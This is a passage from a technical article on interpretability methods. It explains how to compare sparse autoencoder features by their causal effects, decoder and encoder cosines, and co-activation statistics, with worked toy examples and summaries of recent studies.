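causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(J dⱼ, J dₖ)

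The last term is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. Decoder similarity is the cosine before that transformation. The two cosines are equal if J preserves angles, but if J stretches some directions and flattens others, they may differ in size and even in sign.

The directions (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31) have a cosine of 0.95² − 0.31² ≈ 0.81, which would often pass as a good match. But if the later layers use only the second coordinate, the transformed directions are 0.31 and −0.31, and their cosine is −1. If the features also always fire together in constant proportion, their causal similarity is −1 too, and ablating one raises exactly the outputs that ablating the other lowers.

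This can happen even if the later layers don't completely ignore the first coordinate. The transformed cosine reaches zero when they amplify the second coordinate about three times as much as the first, and falls to about −0.83 at ten times as much. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two directions can have opposite effects at any decoder similarity short of 1. But the effects shrink as the directions approach each other, because only the small part in which they differ reaches the output.

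Orthogonal directions can have identical effects. If the later layers add the two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become 1, so their transformed cosine is 1 even though their decoder similarity is 0.

| Case | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity | Transformed cosine | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one direction, split over separate inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| orthogonal directions firing together, J preserves angles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
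| orthogonal directions firing together, J adds the coordinates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| nearly parallel directions firing together, J reads only the second coordinate | 0.81 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

### The bound and its assumptions

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the factorization implies that the magnitude of causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. For example, two features with an activation similarity of 0.3 can't have a causal similarity of 0.8, whatever their directions. This bound depends on several assumptions, but where they hold, we could rule out candidates by measuring activations, which takes much less compute than ablating features one by one.

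Causal similarity is defined only when both features affect the output. In the "starts with S" example, suppose the chosen output depends only on the first letter. The first dictionary's "short" feature then has no effect, and its causal similarity with any other feature is zero divided by zero.

J must also be the same for every input, but in a real network it varies because the later layers respond differently to the same change in different contexts. Suppose two features have the same kind of effect and both fire at 1 on one token, where the later layers are ten times as sensitive as elsewhere. Each feature also fires alone at 1 on one other token. The activation similarity is 1/2, but the causal similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the shared token dominates the average. Suvorikova and colleagues give a bound that still holds when J varies. It replaces activation similarity with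 a version that weights each activation by how strongly the later layers respond to that feature's direction on that input. Computing the weights requires information about J, so this version loses much of the convenience of activation similarity.

Finally, the ablation has to be small enough for a straight line to describe its effect. Imagine a network with one activation value z and the output z − 2z³. At z = 0 the output rises with slope 1, so the linear formula predicts that subtracting 1 will lower the output by 1. The output actually rises by 1. Even the sign of the prediction is wrong, although the curve has no curvature at the starting point. What matters is the curvature along the whole path from the original vector to the ablated one. If H is an upper limit on that curvature, the linear formula's value for causal similarity is off by at most

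2Rⱼ/Eⱼ + 2Rₖ/Eₖ, where Rⱼ = ½ H √E[hⱼ⁴]

and Eⱼ is the root-mean-square size of feature j's effect. The fourth power gives a lot of weight to inputs on which a feature fires very strongly, so the formula is least dependable for features with occasional large activations and small effects. Removing only a fraction of each contribution reduces the error bound roughly in proportion to that fraction.

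### Features that never fire together

Two features that never fire on the same input have a causal similarity of exactly zero, provided each has some effect on the output. On every input at least one of them is inactive, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so the inner product of their effects is zero. This holds even if J varies between inputs and the ablations are large.

This can mislead. The two "Monday" features from a split might both make "morning" more likely as the next word, by the same amount for the same activation, but they would still score zero. Two features that always fire together but affect unrelated outputs would also score zero. Scores between 0 and 1 are just as ambiguous, since 0.25 can be the product of 0.25 and 1 or of 0.5 and 0.5.

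A similarity of zero is right for the "Monday" features if the goal is to replace one ablation with another, because neither feature can stand in for the other on any input. But it hides the fact that they do the same job in different contexts, which matters to someone grouping features by function. Reporting activation similarity and the transformed cosine separately serves both purposes. In a real network the transformed cosine varies with the input, but a researcher can average it over a sample that includes inputs on which neither feature fires.

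### How often the measures agree

All of these conflicts come from constructed examples, artificial data or toy networks. In dictionaries trained on real language models, features with similar directions often have similar firing patterns. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5, the coefficient of determination between decoder and activation similarity was 0.87, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. One pair with a decoder similarity of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens.

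This result supports using decoder similarity to find close counterparts, as Leask and colleagues did. It gives little evidence about pairs below 0.5, and the restriction excludes every pair that fires together but writes very different directions. Many features also have no close counterpart. In the wider dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features had low decoder similarity with every feature in the narrower one. A feature for the phrase "make sure", for example, reached only about 0.3.

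Leask and colleagues preferred decoder similarity because it takes less compute than activation similarity and captures a feature's effect on the reconstruction. It does capture that effect, but later layers transform the reconstruction before the model produces its output, so features with matched directions may not have matched effects on the output. Li uses ablation to test whether they do.

The link between direction and firing also seems to depend on the layer. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, to measure how often features in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B fired in the same texts as their nearest neighbours by decoder similarity. Neighbours fired together more than randomly chosen pairs did, but the difference was smaller in layer 0, the earliest, than in layer 12, in the middle of the network. One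 possible reason is that many features in early layers respond to a single token. Li, Michaud and colleagues also found that the main axis of difference between words in layer 0 tracked word length, which has little to do with whether two words occur in the same text.

They count two features as firing together if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens, so the count measures whether features share a topic, such as mathematics or computer code. This is useful evidence about which features lie near each other within a dictionary, but weaker evidence that a neighbour in another dictionary could replace a feature token by token.

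Choi and colleagues checked this more directly for comparisons between seeds. They trained dictionaries of 12,288 features on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, using seven training methods. For each method, they paired features from different seeds one to one, first by direction and then by average activation on 50,000 images. The choice of measure made little difference. For TopK dictionaries, the average decoder similarity of the pairs was 0.558 when matched by direction and 0.525 when matched by activation. The training methods also ranked the same under both measures, except that two with nearly equal decoder scores changed places.

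The scores agreed less well than the pairings did. One method, MP-SAE, picks features one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. With features paired by direction, it ranked second of the seven methods on decoder similarity, at 0.694, but sixth on the correlation between activations, at 0.276. Its features would therefore rank much higher for reproducibility in a study that reported only directions than in one that reported only activations.

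Suvorikova and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction in very small dictionaries, which they trained from five seeds on a tiny language model. Each dictionary had 64 features, 16 of which fired on each token. Only about 1% of the features had a counterpart in another seed with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, but 29% had one with an activation similarity that high on texts about families, and 31% did on texts about animals. Part of this gap comes from using the same threshold for two different scales. Two unrelated features that each fire at a constant strength on a quarter of all tokens have an activation similarity of 0.25, while unrelated directions have a cosine near zero on average. Ordinary correlation removes this baseline by subtracting each feature's average activation. Using it lowered the mean score of the best one-to-one pairing on the family texts from 0.57 to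 0.48, compared with 0.41 for decoder similarity.

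## Comparing the directions features write

Decoder similarity uses only the weights of the two dictionaries. Researchers don't have to choose a text or run the network, so the score doesn't depend on inputs as RSA does, and two groups with the same weights get the same score. But a cosine still depends on how the researcher treats signs and which inner product defines the angle. It's also hard to tell whether 0.3 is high without knowing what unrelated directions would score.

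### Computing the cosines

The first step is to scale every decoder direction to length one, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues do in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). If each dictionary's directions are the rows of a matrix, multiplying the first matrix by the transpose of the second gives every cosine between the two dictionaries at once. Two dictionaries of 24,576 features each yield about 604 million cosines, which a graphics processor can compute in seconds. The largest cosine in a feature's row identifies its closest counterpart in the second dictionary.

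Many researchers then count a feature as found again if that largest cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees or less. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask call their choice of this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly predicted whether adding a feature from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 would improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. Of the 657 features at or below 0.7, 628 improved it. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 made it worse, but the other 281 improved it. So in this one pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, the threshold worked well as a test for new information and less well as a test for duplicates.

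Later studies have kept the 0.7 threshold but use it in different rules. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if it reaches 0.7 in all the other runs and unstable if it reaches 0.7 in none of them, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Li suggests reporting both how many pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass a test on the network's output, since a high cosine doesn't guarantee that a pair will pass the test.

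The sign of the cosine matters because feature activations are never negative. A feature can add its direction but can't subtract it, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of an axis. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found such pairs within single dictionaries, with cosines near −1 between their encoder rows and between their decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares features across seeds by the absolute value of the cosine. Ignoring the sign can match a feature with its opposite, as in the earlier toy-network test. It is safer to keep the sign unless the question is whether both dictionaries cover the same axis.

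### What unrelated directions score

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. To see why, let the first direction be the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to one, so each square averages 1/d. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.036.

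A best match is the largest of many cosines, so it tends to be higher than a single cosine even when the directions are random. For n random candidates in d dimensions, a common approximation of its expected value is √(2 ln n / d), which gives 0.16 for 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. This is slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.147.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of one cosine | Expected best of 24,576 |
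|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.48 |
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 2,304 (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.021 | 0.085 |
| 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.016 | 0.064 |

A best match of 0.45 is therefore unremarkable in a toy model with 64 dimensions but very strong evidence of a relationship in GPT-2. The closest counterpart to the earlier "make sure" feature among the 768 features of the smaller dictionary was a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report", with a cosine of 0.352. Random directions would have reached only about 0.12, so the two features are probably related but clearly not the same. Even at a cosine of 0.7, about half of a direction's squared length lies outside the direction it matches.

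Uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real decoder directions don't spread evenly through the space. Suppose every direction has a cosine of 0.4 with one common axis and is otherwise random. Two of them then have an average cosine of 0.4² = 0.16, even if they have nothing else in common. Researchers can check for this using the cosines of all pairs, which they have already computed. If most of these are well above zero, a match has to beat that level, not just the random baseline.

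### Choosing an inner product

The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. Scaling the first axis down tenfold, which only changes its unit of measurement, turns them into (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.8) and lowers their cosine to 0.07.

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines lengths and angles. The general form is xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The cosine becomes

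cos_M(x, y) = xᵀMy / √(xᵀMx × yᵀMy)

The ordinary dot product sets M to the identity matrix, which weights all axes equally. Scaling the first axis down tenfold is the same as giving it a weight of 0.01 in M. The transformed cosine from the comparison of effects also fits this form, with M = JᵀJ, as long as J doesn't map any direction to zero. Choosing M, even the identity, means deciding which differences between directions matter.

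### Whether rescaling makes cosines arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this choice is arbitrary in some trained models. They studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. If two films are at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and a user is at (1, 1), the predictions are 1 and 1.4. Multiplying the first entry of every user vector by ten and dividing the first entry of every film vector by ten moves the user to (10, 1) and the films to (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.8). The predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the films drops from 0.6 to 0.07.

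A training objective that depends only on the predictions gives no reason to prefer either version. Steck and colleagues prove this for a linear model with a common penalty on the size of the predictions. When the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common penalty, applied to the user and item vectors separately, determines the cosines uniquely. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are good measures of similarity.

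*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If training holds every item vector at length one, the rescaling above is no longer allowed, because it would shorten both films' vectors. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the optimiser has already settled on an arbitrary scaling. Bouhsine claims to prove that the constraint rules out every rescaling, which is slightly too strong. If every item vector lies at 45 degrees to both axes, one axis can be stretched and the other shrunk so that every length stays at one but the angles between vectors change. This can't happen with a large and varied set of vectors.

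Rescaling doesn't change the cosines between SAE decoder directions, because a cosine ignores the length of each direction. An SAE also approximates one table, the activation vectors, by the product of two others, the feature activations and the decoder directions. Each entry that Steck and colleagues rescale corresponds to a single SAE feature. Rescaling a feature can make its direction ten times as long and its activations ten times as small, as the example did with the films' first entry. Paulo and Belrose point out that unit-length directions remove this freedom, but decoder cosines would be the same without that constraint.

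Only stretching the activation space itself would change decoder cosines. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if the activation vectors are transformed, and the decoder directions and encoder rows are adjusted to match, every feature fires exactly as before. But the transformation also stretches the reconstruction errors, so the squared error changes unless the transformation only rotates or reflects the space. Training an SAE on squared error therefore amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product, up to an overall scale.

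This commitment comes from the researcher's choice of loss, and preprocessing can change it. Some researchers whiten the activations before training, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Cosines in the whitened space use a different M from cosines in the original space. Dictionaries trained with different preprocessing need to be converted to the same coordinates before their directions are compared.

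Yao and colleagues argue more broadly that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, isn't a definite claim until its proponents state which group of transformations counts as mere changes of description. A claim about cosines still holds after rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not after stretches. A claim that two sets of directions span the same subspace holds after stretches as well.

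The network's architecture limits this choice. An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change the angles between keys almost arbitrarily. The cosines between the decoder directions of an SAE trained on keys would then change too. The same transformation has no effect on the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs on which researchers train many SAEs. Two dictionaries trained on the keys of one fixed model are still comparable, because they share its coordinates. But a finding about angles in key space describes one set of weights, and another set could compute the same function with different angles.

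### An inner product based on the output

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing M so that concepts that can vary independently lie at right angles. For example, a writer can change the gender of "king" to get "queen", or change its language to get the French "roi". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how this "causal inner product" unifies two senses of a concept's direction, one for measuring the concept and one for changing it.

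The formula uses the output vectors of the vocabulary. Each token has one, and its dot product with the final activation vector gives the token's logit. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, write the inner product of two output vectors g and g′ as

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g′

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors. Decoder directions add to the activation vector instead of reading from it, so the corresponding form for them is dᵀ Σ d′, without the inverse. This is the covariance, over the vocabulary, of the logit changes that the two directions cause. At the last layer it therefore gives nearly the same cosine as the comparison of transformed directions, with J as the matrix of output vectors. The only differences are that it subtracts the average logit change, which has no effect on the probabilities, and leaves out the normalisation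 that many models apply just before the output.

The main evidence for the causal inner product was that independent concepts come out nearly orthogonal under it. Lee and colleagues report a serious objection from Golechha and Nandi, who observed that random concepts also become nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. Later work by Golechha and others showed that whitening can produce this result even for vectors with no causal separation. Chance explains much of this, since a typical cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions is only 0.016. We would therefore expect values near zero even if the inner product captured nothing about how the concepts relate.

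Marinov and colleagues accept this and look at the exceptions. They used the causal inner product to compare 28 pairs of languages in three models. Most pairs with no language in common were close to orthogonal, and the larger overlaps tended to follow known relationships between languages. This pattern is better evidence because chance doesn't predict which pairs should overlap.

The proposal is of limited use for SAE decoders. Lee and colleagues stress that its theory covers only the last layer, but many dictionaries come from the middle of the network, where later layers still transform the direction. A researcher could use an estimate of J there, but that requires running the network on data, and the main advantage of decoder cosines is that they can be computed without it.

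### When one component dominates the activations

Decoder cosines can also mislead when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Language models produce "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens. These values help the tokens attract attention from other tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models and found that the first principal component contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

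One study trained TopK dictionaries from several seeds and ranked the features by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction loss rises when a feature's activation is set to zero in the reconstruction. A feature counted as matched if its highest signed cosine with a feature from another run was at least 0.7. The most important features were matched less often than features chosen at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models showed the same pattern about as strongly.

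This is because each run rebuilds the dominant component from different features. Suppose that component lies along (1, 0, 0) and has a value of 10 on some token. One run can use features with directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), both firing at 10. Their second coordinates cancel, and the sum is (10, 0, 0). Another run can get the same sum from (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). The cosine between any direction in the first run and any in the second is only 0.25, and Delisle and Tan prove that it can be made arbitrarily small.

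The same construction explains why these features seem so important. Ablating one of the first run's features leaves (5, −8.7, 0) or (5, 8.7, 0). This halves the dominant component but also creates a large error on the second axis, where the two contributions had cancelled. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant component. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss.

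They call these features "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the features that fired regularly. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles had a match in another run. In half the models, the dictionary also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along the dominant component, and these recurred in every run. Features with hardly any component in that direction were about as reproducible as the dictionary overall.

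The runs all reconstruct the same component, but with different individual directions. The low cosines accurately measure that difference in direction, but they are not evidence that the runs recovered different components.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant component from each activation vector, train the SAE on the remainder and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside the dominant component also improved by 0.8% to 33.9% across the models. For an existing dictionary, they leave features out of the ranking if their squared cosine with the dominant component is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of the features and requires no retraining.

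| Model | Variance in dominant component | All features matched | Top 50 matched | Top 50 after filtering | Top 50 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

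Neither remedy makes dictionaries much more reproducible overall, and in GPT-2 retraining slightly lowered the share of all features with a match, to 44.3%. The remedies do change which features rank highest. The new top features have smaller effects (in GPT-2, filtering cut the average rise in loss from 0.0966 to 0.0130) but seem more useful. Delisle and Tan edited five top features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After filtering, they succeeded in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively.

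A penalty on total activation also works. In the example above, the pair of features has a total activation of 20, while a single feature along the dominant component has only 10. A TopK rule limits how many features fire but not how strongly, so it doesn't favour either option. Adding a penalty raised the share of matched top-50 features in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. The same kind of pressure favours absorption, so the penalty may make that problem worse.

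The figure of 47 in 50 also depends on how the ranking defines importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each positive activation with another positive value of the same feature, rather than zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match without any remedy. When they instead left the first token of each text out of the ranking, 70% did. In Pythia-1.4B, the first change raised the share only to 27.5%. The problem was absent from both Gemma models and from Pythia-1.4B's final layer, where the dominant component held just 11% of the variance.

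A dominant component can raise cosines as well as lower them. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.85 with it, that component alone contributes 0.72 to their cosine with each other, enough to pass the usual threshold even if the rest of each direction is unrelated. Delisle and Tan checked for this by removing the component from matched pairs and recomputing the cosine. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the remaining parts was 0.165 without the activation penalty and 0.831 with it, so the matches found with the penalty were real. The check needs only a sample of activations to find the component, and is worth doing wherever one direction accounts for most of the variance.

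### Comparing encoder rows as well

Encoder rows can also be compared by cosine similarity, but they are less suitable for identifying a feature. Bussmann and Leask adopt an argument from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that training shapes an encoder row partly to avoid interference from other features. A feature's encoder row can therefore change because neighbouring features changed.

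The two dictionaries in the earlier absorption example show this. Their "starts with S" features have the same decoder direction, but the encoder rows, (1, 0) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.71 because the second feature doesn't fire on "short", which the "short" feature covers instead. The "short" features can have encoder rows of (0, 1) and (0, 1.41), which gives an encoder cosine of 1, while their decoder cosine is 0.71. A high decoder cosine with a lower encoder cosine is a reason to suspect that one feature fails to fire on some inputs it should. The opposite pattern suggests that the features respond to the same thing but one also writes something extra.

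In trained dictionaries, disagreement more often means that a feature has no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose matched two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. Both cosines were usually low when the two procedures gave a feature different partners, and higher when they gave it the same one. Paulo and Belrose therefore count a feature as shared only if both procedures give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This makes the test stricter and still requires no data.

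The agreement also holds for dictionaries trained on different text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) compared general-purpose dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models with their own dictionaries trained on medical questions. Most features with a high decoder cosine also had a high encoder cosine, but a smaller group matched different features depending on whether encoder or decoder directions were compared.

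*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a third cosine, between a feature's own encoder row and its own decoder direction. It excludes features at 0.1 or below as dead or badly formed. Most features in its dictionaries fell clearly on one side or the other, so the exact cut-off made little difference. This comparison depends on the inner product in a way that the others don't, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, vectors for reading and vectors for writing transform differently. If the first axis stretches tenfold, a decoder direction of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but an encoder row of (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same activations. Their cosine falls from 1 to about 0.2, although the feature still fires on the same inputs.

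Two features can fire on the same inputs even when their encoder rows have a low cosine. If the third entry of every activation vector is zero, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3) give identical activations, but their cosine is only 0.32. Real activations usually vary at least a little in every direction, but they vary much more in some than in others, and encoder rows can differ in the low-variance directions with little effect on when their features fire. A better comparison weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For encoder rows w and w′, it uses wᵀCw′ in place of the dot product, where C is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. The resulting cosine is the correlation between the two features' inputs before the encoder sets negative values to zero. Estimating C takes data, though, and a researcher who has that data could record the feature activations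 themselves.

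## Comparing when features fire

A researcher can compare when two features fire by recording their activations. The activations only need to come from the same inputs, so the features can belong to different models. The result can be completely different from that of comparing the features' directions. It depends on the text, how close together two firings must be to count as simultaneous, how strong an activation must be to count as firing, and the statistic used. Published studies differ in all of these.

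### Corpus, window and threshold

The corpus has to contain the inputs that the question is about. A feature for Korean text never fires in an English corpus, so it gets no meaningful score there. Researchers also commonly leave out the special token that many language models put at the start of a text, where activations are often extreme. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) excludes such tokens before counting anything.

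The window is the stretch of text within which two firings count as simultaneous. A window of one token suits someone who wants to replace one feature with another, because the replacement has to fire on the same tokens. A document-length window picks up features that share a subject, such as those for "Monday" and "Tuesday".

Longer windows also raise some scores even when the features are unrelated. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on a random 0.1% of tokens. Both fire on only 0.05% of the tokens where at least one fires. In blocks of 256 tokens, each feature appears in 23% of the blocks, and both appear in 13% of the blocks that contain at least one. In blocks of 1,024 tokens, that share rises to 47%.

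Most of the statistics also require a threshold above which a feature counts as firing. In an earlier example, the France feature had activations of 2, 3 and 0 on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Tokyo", and a feature from another dictionary had activations of 1, 3 and 1. With a threshold of 0, both features fire on two of the three tokens where at least one fires. With a threshold of 1, both fire on one of two such tokens, and with a threshold of 2, on one of one.

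Li, Michaud and colleagues count only activations above 1 as firings, which can exclude every firing of a feature whose activations are all small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets the threshold at the median of all positive activations in the dictionary. This removes about half of all firings and can remove every firing of a weak feature. Winnicki and colleagues set a threshold for each feature based on its distribution of activations. Their rule treats weak and strong features more evenly, but each feature's firing rate then depends partly on the rule. Since no threshold is clearly right, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with several.

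### Seven statistics and three pairs

Of *N* windows, both features fire in *a*, only the first fires in *b*, only the second in *c*, and neither in *d*.

| Statistic | Formula | Windows where neither fires |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | ignored |
| Dice | 2a / (2a + b + c) | ignored |
| overlap coefficient | a / (a + min(b, c)) | ignored |
| simple matching | (a + d) / N | count as agreement |
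| phi | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | help to set the chance level |
| normalised mutual information | I / √(H₁H₂) | help to set the chance level |
| cosine of activation strengths | Σh₁h₂ / √(Σh₁² Σh₂²) | ignored |

Mutual information, I, is how much knowing whether one feature fires reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p(s, t) ln [p(s, t) / (p(s) p(t))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of firing and not firing, and p is the share of windows with each combination. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two features, −Σ p(s) ln p(s), which measure the uncertainty about each feature on its own. The last row is the activation similarity from before, the only one of the seven measures that uses the strength of each firing.

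The table below applies all seven measures to three invented pairs of features in a sample of a million tokens. In the nested pair, one feature fires on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%, all within that 1%. In the independent pair, each feature fires on 20% of tokens, regardless of whether the other fires. In the disjoint pair, each feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, and the two never fire together. For the cosine, we assume every firing has the same strength.

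| Statistic | Nested | Independent | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Dice | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| overlap coefficient | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| simple matching | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.9998 |
| phi | 0.10 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| normalised mutual information | 0.06 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| cosine of activation strengths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

For the nested pair, a is 100, b is 0, c is 9,900 and d is 990,000. Jaccard is therefore 100 / 10,000, or 0.01, and simple matching is 990,100 / 1,000,000, or 0.9901. Simple matching gives its highest score to the two features that never fire together. It is close to useless for sparse features, because any two rare features are both inactive almost everywhere.

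Jaccard, Dice and cosine similarity rank the independent pair above the nested one because they don't correct for chance. Phi and mutual information correct for it, so both are zero for the independent pair.

Whether the nested pair should score 0.01 or 1 depends on the question. One feature fires a hundred times as often as the other, so they aren't duplicates, and the Jaccard score of 0.01 reflects that. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses Jaccard to look for redundant features among siblings in a learned hierarchy. In one dictionary for the image model CLIP, about 1,700 features had a Jaccard score above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

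The overlap coefficient is useful for finding a narrow feature inside a broad one, as can happen when a feature splits. But if two features are unrelated, its expected value is the firing rate of the more frequent one, so a feature that fires on 90% of tokens will have an overlap of about 0.9 with nearly every other feature. The overlap of 1 in the nested pair is impressive because chance would give 0.01.

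Mutual information has a different weakness. It doesn't distinguish features that tend to fire together from features that tend not to. Two features that each fire in half of all documents, but never in the same one, have a normalised mutual information of 1, while their phi is −1. This hardly matters for rare features, as the rare disjoint pair shows.

All the yes-or-no statistics come from the same four counts, so readers can compute any of them if a study reports a, b, c and d.

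### Unequal firing rates

Ecologists face the same difficulty when asking whether two species tend to live in the same places. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) show in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* that Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient all depend on how common the species are. They propose an index, α, that does not, and report that reanalysing published data with it leads to very different biological conclusions. A follow-up paper on *CooccurrenceAffinity*, software for the index, notes that two species with a Jaccard score of 0.6 can have either a strong negative or a strong positive association.

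Jaccard can be the same for two pairs of features even when one pair fires together less often than chance and the other much more often. Two features that each fire on 80% of tokens must coincide on at least 60%, and if they coincide on exactly 60%, phi is −0.25. Two features that each fire on 0.8% of tokens and coincide on 0.6% have a phi of 0.75. Jaccard is 0.6 for both pairs.

Phi has its own problem with unequal rates. Neuroscientists know it from spike trains, the recorded sequences of a neuron's firings. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* shows that the correlation between two trains can't reach 1 unless both contain the same number of spikes, even when the neurons are as synchronised as they can be. For features with firing rates p and q, where p is the smaller, the highest possible phi is

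√(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

The nested pair's phi of 0.10 already equals this maximum. The neuroscience paper suggests dividing phi by the maximum, which would raise the pair's score to 1. The corrected phi, like the overlap coefficient, would then give nested and identical pairs the same score.

Cutts and Eglen (2014), in *Detecting pairwise correlations in spike trains*, found that the standard measure in studies of spontaneous activity in the retina depended on firing rate and had no upper limit. They proposed the spike time tiling coefficient:

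½ [(P₁ − T₂) / (1 − P₁T₂) + (P₂ − T₁) / (1 − P₂T₁)]

P₁ is the share of the first neuron's spikes that fall within a short interval of one of the second's, and T₂ is the share of the recording that lies within that interval of the second's spikes. P₂ and T₁ are the same with the neurons swapped. Unrelated neurons have an expected score of zero, whatever their rates. The formula also works with tokens in place of time. With an interval of zero, the nested pair scores about 0.5, because the broad feature always fires when the narrow one does, but the narrow one rarely fires when the broad one does. An interval of one or two tokens would also detect the link between a feature that fires on "San" and one that fires on "Francisco".

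Computing a second statistic takes little extra work. *Acute DOI exposure drives cortical hyperexcitability and functional network remodeling*, a study of a psychedelic drug, estimates every connection between neurons with both ordinary correlation and the tiling coefficient, because firing rates change sharply between conditions. The same reason applies to learned features, whose firing rates change between types of text.

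### What co-activation hides

Token-level co-activation misses the relation between features that cleanly split a broader feature, like the earlier "Monday" pair, but not every split is that clean. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested features that all had coffee-related labels and looked like the result of a split, adding up each feature's activations within each of several categories of coffee-related terms. The features generally responded to all the categories, with no clear preference for their own, which suggests that they had not divided the subject between them.

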